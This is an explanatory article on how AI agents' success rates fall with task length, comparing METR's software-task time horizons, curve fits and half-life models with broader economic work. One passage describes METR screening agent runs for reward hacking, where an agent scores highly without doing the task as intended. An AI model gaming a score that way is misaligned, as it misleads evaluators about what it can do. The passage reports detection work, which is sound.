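# How AI success rates fall with task length: broad economic work compared with narrow benchmarks

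## What do a time horizon and a half-life measure?

AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Researchers use this pattern to express AI ability in units of human working time. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds at a fixed rate, usually half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first measured time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is one point on the curve relating success rate to task length. It doesn't show how steeply the curve falls, and the evidence on that conflicts.

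### Task length and success rate

Task length, or human completion time, is the measured or estimated time a suitably skilled person needs to do a task. METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29%.

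The tasks in the original study ran from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names took a person 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took a minute. Inferring the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, and writing a script to do it, took 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics processors to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies took 8 hours.

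These lengths depend on who does the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as one that takes a new hire or freelancer with little prior context two hours. People who know a project well can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain it. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

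The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the standard for the task. METR runs each AI agent (a model plus the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps) several times on every task and scores each run as a pass or a fail. A 50% success rate at some task length is an average over many tasks, and the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be close to zero or one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, for example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

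### The success-duration curve

The success-duration curve plots the probability of success against task length, measured by human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon by estimating this curve and finding the task length at which it crosses a chosen success rate. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is always shorter. The definition works only if the curve keeps falling as tasks get longer, so that each success rate corresponds to one length.

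Most researchers fit the curve with a logistic function, which is a straight line once probabilities become log-odds. The log-odds of success is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero at 50%, about 1.39 at 80% (where success is four times as likely as failure) and about −1.39 at 20%. The equation is:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(task length)

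When length is measured in minutes, a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope, b, is the change in the log-odds when task length grows tenfold, and it is negative when longer tasks are harder. Because the model uses the logarithm of length, going from 6 minutes to one hour lowers the log-odds by as much as going from one hour to ten hours.

Published slopes come in different units. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the slope per tenfold increase in task length, as above, while Nguyen and Fithian use the slope per doubling and METR uses natural logarithms. Multiplying a slope per doubling by 3.32, or METR's slope parameter by 2.30, gives the size of the slope per tenfold increase.

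### Two agents with the same horizon

Suppose two agents, one steep and one flat, both have a 50% time horizon of two hours, so their log-odds of success are zero at that length. For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds fall by 2 for the steep agent and by 0.3 for the flat agent. On a 12-minute task, which is ten times shorter, the steep agent's log-odds are +2, a success rate of 88%, and the flat agent's are +0.3, or 57%. On a 20-hour task, the log-odds are −2 and −0.3, and the success rates are 12% and 43%.

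To go from 50% to 80% success, each agent has to gain 1.39 in log-odds. The steep agent gains 2 for each tenfold reduction in task length, so it needs 0.69 of a tenfold step, and its 80% time horizon is 4.9 times shorter than two hours. The flat agent gains only 0.3 per step, so it needs 4.6 steps, and its 80% time horizon is about 42,000 times shorter than two hours.

| | Steep agent (slope −2) | Flat agent (slope −0.3) |
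|---|---|---|
| Success at 12 minutes | 88% | 57% |
| Success at 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 20 hours | 12% | 43% |
| 80% time horizon | 24 minutes | 0.17 seconds |

A general formula from METR (2026) gives the same answers. It multiplies the 50% horizon by (1/p − 1) raised to the power 1/β, where p is the required success rate and β is METR's slope parameter, which is 0.87 for the steep agent and 0.13 for the flat one.

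No real task takes a sixth of a second, so the flat agent effectively has no 80% horizon. It fails often on short work and only slightly more often on long work. Although the two-hour figure is the same for both agents, the steep agent is better for someone who needs dependable help with ten-minute jobs. The flat agent is better for twenty-hour jobs whose results are easy to check, because it finishes more than three times as many of them.

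The flat agent's horizon is also much more sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. If its true success rate at two hours were just over 52% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would double to four hours. The steep agent's true rate would have to be 65% for its horizon to double.

The loss in percentage points varies with task length even when the slope in log-odds is constant. The steep agent's success rate drops from 98% to 88% when tasks lengthen from 1.2 to 12 minutes, then to 50% when they lengthen to two hours. Slopes in log-odds, unlike losses in percentage points, therefore allow comparison between agents with very different success rates.

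Real agents can switch order in the same way. In the figures METR first published in late 2025, the 50% time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% success the order reversed, with 27 minutes for Claude and 32 minutes for the OpenAI model, because Claude's success curve was flatter. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

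The 80% and 50% horizons are not fully independent, because both come from the same logistic curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its height at short ones. METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on tasks near an agent's 20% horizon can lower its estimated 80% horizon. The method is less reliable at higher success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, extended the same curve to 99% and got less than a minute. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length.

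### The half-life

A half-life is the task length over which an agent's success rate halves, assuming the agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of task length, given none so far. If the hazard rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 0.1% of twenty-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes. Under this assumption the half-life equals the 50% time horizon. Without it, an agent still has a 50% horizon but no half-life, as with both invented agents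 above. The assumption is hard to verify. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a success-duration curve alone cannot establish it, and Ord has since concluded that hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

### Task length, calendar time and running time

Discussions of time horizons often confuse the fall in success with task length, the improvement of AI over the years, and the time an AI spends working. Internal estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show the difference between the first two. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This gap shows how success fell with task length for agents available in the same month. In March the rates had been 23% and 13%, and the increase by October shows how much the agents improved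 on tasks of the same length.

Researchers express progress over calendar time in two ways. The horizon doubling time is how long the time horizon at a fixed success rate takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for the period from 2019 to early 2025, and noted that growth may have sped up since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The failure-rate halving time is how long the failure rate at a fixed task length takes to halve. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months; at that pace it would halve in about 14 months.

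Neither figure gives the slope of the success-duration curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that researchers fit the curves without using the AI systems' release dates. Researchers use the dates only afterwards, to plot each system's horizon against its release date. Horizons can grow quickly whether the curves are steep or flat.

The horizon measures how much continuous human labour an agent can replace at a stated success rate. Neither the curve nor the doubling time is calculated from the AI's own running time. If an agent takes a whole day to complete a task that a person could do in an hour, it still counts as a one-hour task. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

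### Narrow benchmarks and broad work

A success-duration curve describes a particular set of tasks, and a different set can give a very different curve. Epoch AI relays the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's example that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those computers could do almost none of the other work that people did for a living.

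A narrow benchmark, such as METR's, is a fixed set of self-contained tasks from one field or a few related ones, with success criteria that a computer can check. Broad, economically valuable tasks are those people are paid to do across many occupations, such as the tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

Success rates fall steeply with task length on METR's software tasks. Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, asked experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. They found a slope of only −0.27 per tenfold increase in length, close to that of the flat agent above. At their average success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points.

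Success appears to fall more slowly with length on broad economic work, but it is unclear whether the difference is real. Length may matter less for office tasks than for programming tasks. The testing also differed. METR scored finished work automatically and mostly timed people doing the tasks, whereas the MIT group relied on workers' ratings and on the durations those workers reported. Errors in reported durations can flatten a curve by themselves, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If some tasks recorded as taking twenty hours really take four, an AI will appear to do better on twenty-hour tasks than it does, and if some recorded at ten minutes really take an hour, it will appear to do worse on ten-minute tasks.

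## How steeply does success fall on METR's software tasks?

On METR's software tasks, each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by between about 1.3 and 2.3, depending on the model. These curves are five to nine times as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues at MIT found for ordinary job tasks, which has a slope of −0.27. Making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success to about a seventh at a slope of −2, and to about three-quarters at a slope of −0.27.

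METR's slopes depend on which tasks it chose, how it timed people and what kind of curve it fitted.

### Choosing the tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. Most come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research projects, all of which METR rates at eight hours. The shortest tasks, which METR calls Software Atomic Actions, are single steps in a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to test models released before 2023, such as GPT-2 (2019), which had a 50% time horizon of two seconds.

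METR's original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. The update added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and revised the definition or human time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it changed or dropped had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

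Task lengths are unevenly spread. The 66 Software Atomic Actions make up 29% of the current suite, and only 14% of tasks take eight hours or longer. No task takes more than 30 hours.

### Timing people

The contractors who attempt METR's tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

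A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts only. If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, its length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average would be 3.7 hours. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make its tasks about 25% longer.

METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that it takes more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

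METR estimates the length of any task that no human attempted or finished. These made up 12% of tasks (21 of 169) in the original study and 29% in Time Horizon 1.1. The share is far higher among the longest tasks, and METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's task lengths contain large errors, whether they come from timing people or from estimates. In a METR note of March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, compared different people's times on the same task, and compared estimates with the times people later took. About 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at 12 hours based on an estimate could therefore easily take 4 hours or 30.

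### Running and scoring the agents

METR first tests a new model on a small practice set of tasks, to choose the software around it and fix avoidable failures. It then does six independent runs of each task in the main suite, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. The original study used eight runs. METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

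A program scores each run. Many tasks are naturally pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On HCAST, this is the target score that METR gave the human contractors. On RE-Bench, it is the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. METR also searches the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the score.

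Repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time. The expected figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities. The precision of the curve therefore depends mainly on the number of tasks.

### Fitting the curve

METR fits a separate logistic curve to each agent's results. In METR's notation, the equation is:

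log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Many tasks are similar, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

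Task length predicts success well on this suite. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models on each task and found that the logarithm of the time humans need accounted for about 80% of the variation. The relationship is less regular for individual models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on the first suite's tasks of one to two hours and never on those of two to four hours. The model's fitted curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and ran below its actual results between 30 minutes and two hours.

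### Slopes from published horizons

METR publishes horizons instead of slopes, but a pair of horizons is enough to work out the slope. The log-odds are 0 at the 50% horizon and 1.386 at the 80% horizon. Dividing this difference by the distance between the two horizons, in tenfold steps, gives:

slope = −1.386 ÷ log₁₀(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio is 4, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.602, so the slope is −2.30 natural log-odds of success per tenfold increase in task length.

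| Model | METR's estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 1 hour | 15 minutes | 4.0 | −2.30 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 | −1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | −1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 | −1.37 |

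In Barry's note, the corrected 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% above the original figure.

A tenfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by 10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 7 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and by about 4 for the two Opus models.

### Have the curves become flatter?

Most of the evidence suggests that the fitting method makes the strongest models' curves look flatter than they are, which would explain why newer Claude models appear to have flatter curves in the table.

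Part of the effect came from a mistake in METR's fitting code, which until 3 March 2026 included a penalty that pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The first three rows of the table predate this correction.

Failures on easy tasks have a larger effect. A steep logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds the same penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. The best way to reduce this penalty is to flatten the whole curve. When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, there are few results on longer tasks to make the curve steeper again.

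Barry tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. These figures imply a slope of about −2.1, compared with −1.37 before the change. Most of the apparent flatness of the model's curve therefore came from occasional failures on short tasks. Those failures matter to anyone relying on the model, but they don't show that it performs unusually well on long tasks.

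Errors in task lengths also flatten the curve through attenuation. Barry estimated this effect using SIMEX, or simulation and extrapolation. He added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, which implies a slope of about −1.8. The correction is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

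The best evidence on whether models differ in steepness comes from testing predictions on held-out tasks. Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted curves to the rest, and checked how well they predicted the missing results. He compared METR's method with about ten alternatives, and the most accurate was a logistic curve with a single slope for all models. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, the shared slope was more accurate than METR's own fit on 11 of 12 measures.

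Barry's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which assume that all models share one slope, imply a slope of about −1.9. That would put every model's 80% horizon at roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. There are too few tasks to rule out modest differences in slope between models, but giving each model its own slope adds more noise than information.

Older data also suggest that the slope has stayed nearly constant. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The ratio between the two horizons, which determines the slope, therefore barely changed.

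### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Given the 50% horizon, the slope and the 80% horizon determine each other, so they are equally uncertain. Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 critique, which Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Moss used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Unlike METR's curve, which has one success rate for each task length, his model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

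The 80% horizon can mean the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task of that length chosen at random. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance on the average one-hour task, and that a third of one-hour tasks are average, a third are harder by 3 in log-odds and a third are easier by 3. Its chances are 80%, 17% and 99%, and the mean is 65%, so one hour is its 80% horizon only by the first definition. The harder tasks lower the mean more than the easier ones raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. At 50% the two effects cancel out, so both definitions give the same horizon.

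Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for average tasks and less than one minute for random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

This gap is probably exaggerated. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, both hard and easy, so its 80% horizon is already closer to the random-task definition, as Moss later accepted. His model also treats errors in the recorded lengths as real differences in difficulty, which makes the tasks' difficulty look more varied than it is. When Barry corrected for those errors, the 80% horizons of most models rose. The critique does show that reasonable changes to the statistical model can shift an 80% horizon several-fold, and that METR's confidence intervals don't account for this.

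### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length assumes that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to log length with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, and used the same spline for all the AIs so that all their results would determine its shape. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each AI, and these predicted no better than simpler curves.

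The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one, even though it takes a person eight times as long. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again.

The same proportional growth in horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

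The more flexible models predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the flexible models give horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The flexible and logistic curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch has little effect on the horizons of recent AIs.

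A single number for the slope hides how much the slope varies. Over one stretch of task lengths that spans more than a tenfold range, success on METR's own tasks hardly depends on length.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore reliably tracks overall ability on its tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve could flatten again or become steeper.

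### How fast horizons have grown

METR's estimates of the horizon doubling time depend on the period and the suite.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row for the newer suite includes old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Growth since 2023 looks faster on the newer suite because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

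The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in human times. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if the error grows with task difficulty, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

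Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They attribute at least some of the difference to errors in the time estimates, which came from people judging how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Those estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, so the weaker models' horizons came out too short and growth looked too fast.

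### The ceiling of the old suite

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and a handful of results could change their horizons a lot. Barry recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

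In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes nearly all of them, the results may not show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

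METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

### How clean tasks differ from real work

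METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, which often depends on other people, on earlier conversations and on standards that no program can apply. It therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier tasks than on the cleaner ones, but improved over time at a similar rate on both. In the failed runs the researchers read, agents seemed to struggle most when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in 16 of 32 failed runs.

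Automatic scoring can also overstate how useful the results are. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* looked at code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. All the changes passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

If messiness reduced the log-odds of success by the same amount at every task length, the curve would shift down and the horizon would shrink, but the slope would stay the same. The slope would change if messiness had more effect at some lengths than at others. Long projects in real workplaces usually involve more collaboration and less clearly defined goals than short jobs, which could make the curve for real work steeper than METR's. METR's suite can't test this, because even its longest tasks are self-contained.

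## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of work?

AI agents probably do not fail at a constant rate per minute of work, although a constant rate roughly describes how their success falls with task length on METR's software tasks. Their success falls more gradually than a constant rate predicts. An agent that attempts the same task several times also tends to pass every time or fail every time, which would be unlikely if failures were random slips.

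### Ord's model

In his 2025 paper, Ord asked what it means for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, when the longer task may be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. He proposed that every minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, carries the same risk of a fatal error, so longer tasks give the agent more chances to fail.

Let S(t) be the agent's success rate on tasks that take a person t hours. To finish a task of a + b hours, the agent has to get through the first a hours and then the remaining b hours. If the risk depends only on the amount of work, the two chances multiply:

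S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

Only an exponential curve has this property at every length. Setting the success rate to 50% at the half-life gives:

success rate = 2^(−task length ÷ half-life)

The formula applies even if a task does not divide into equal steps. It gives the same chance of success for one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

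An agent with a half-life of one hour therefore succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The horizon at any other success rate p also follows from the half-life:

horizon at p = half-life × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, or 19 minutes for this agent. The 90% horizon is about a seventh (9 minutes), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth (52 seconds). Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

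### How well the half-life fits METR's data

Kwa and colleagues charted six agents' success rates by task length and fitted a logistic curve to each. Ord drew exponential curves over the same charts. They fitted better than the logistic curves for some agents, worse for others, and about as well overall. Before comparing the fits, he considered the exponential more likely because it has one adjustable parameter and the logistic curve has two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, but wrote that someone should.

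His best numerical check used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Later models fit less well. A constant failure rate implies that every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but in METR's published figures the ratio is 5.1 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6.

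The slopes don't fit a constant failure rate either. A constant rate produces a slope of about −2.3 per tenfold increase in length on very short tasks, where it is shallowest, and −3.2 where success is 50%. METR's published horizons imply slopes between −1.35 and −2.3, and Barry's shared-slope fit gives about −1.9, which is also too shallow. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of −0.27 on job tasks, less than one-eighth as steep as the shallowest slope a constant rate can produce.

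Ord limited his claim to METR's suite and said that the rate was only roughly constant. He noted that a computer could score every task in the suite, that no task involved working with other agents, and that limits on resources were loose. He wrote that it was unknown whether the constant-rate model applied to other kinds of task.

He also noticed that people did not follow the model. Contractors succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark. A constant failure rate would put their success at about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. The flatter curve could also come from averaging contractors of different ability.

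### Letting the risk change with length

The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, adds one more number to Ord's model:

success rate = exp(−C × length^k)

C sets the overall level of risk, and k determines how the risk changes with length. The hazard rate is C × k × length^(k − 1). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is below 1, each extra minute adds less risk than the one before, and if k is above 1, it adds more.

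In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate, after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Every AI had a shape parameter, k, significantly below 1, which means its failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord put the typical k at about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people. The table compares three agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

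| | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (typical AI) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success at 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success at 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Ord found that k had changed little as models improved, while the overall hazard rate had dropped. Cutting the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length increases the horizons at all success rates in the same proportion, whatever the value of k. This would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. For example, halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon if k = 1 and makes every horizon about 3.2 times longer if k = 0.6.

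It is unclear which curve is right, because the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's results about equally well and, in Barry's tests for METR, predicted tasks left out of the fit about equally well. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. He leans slightly towards the Weibull and regards all 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

Errors in task lengths also lower the estimate of k. Barry's Weibull horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.50 before he corrected for those errors and about 0.66 after.

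### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

k also comes out below 1 if the hazard rate is constant within every task but differs between tasks. A k below 1 therefore does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it works through a task.

In a hypothetical example, half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The last column of the table shows the success rates that a single constant failure rate would predict, based on the average success rate at 30 minutes.

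| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Single constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.6% |

At four hours the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making tasks longer lowers its average success rate almost entirely through more failures on the easy ones. The average therefore falls more and more slowly. A Weibull curve through the averages at 30 minutes and eight hours has a k of about 0.5, even though the hazard rate is constant within each group.

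The effect doesn't depend on these numbers. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, a constant failure rate gives it a chance of p² on a similar task twice as long. The average of p² over many tasks equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. A single constant rate for all tasks predicts only the square of the average p, so it underestimates average success at double the length whenever tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

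METR's tasks differ in this way, as Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Differences between kinds of work can be even larger. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A suite that combined the two would produce a much flatter curve than either kind of task alone.

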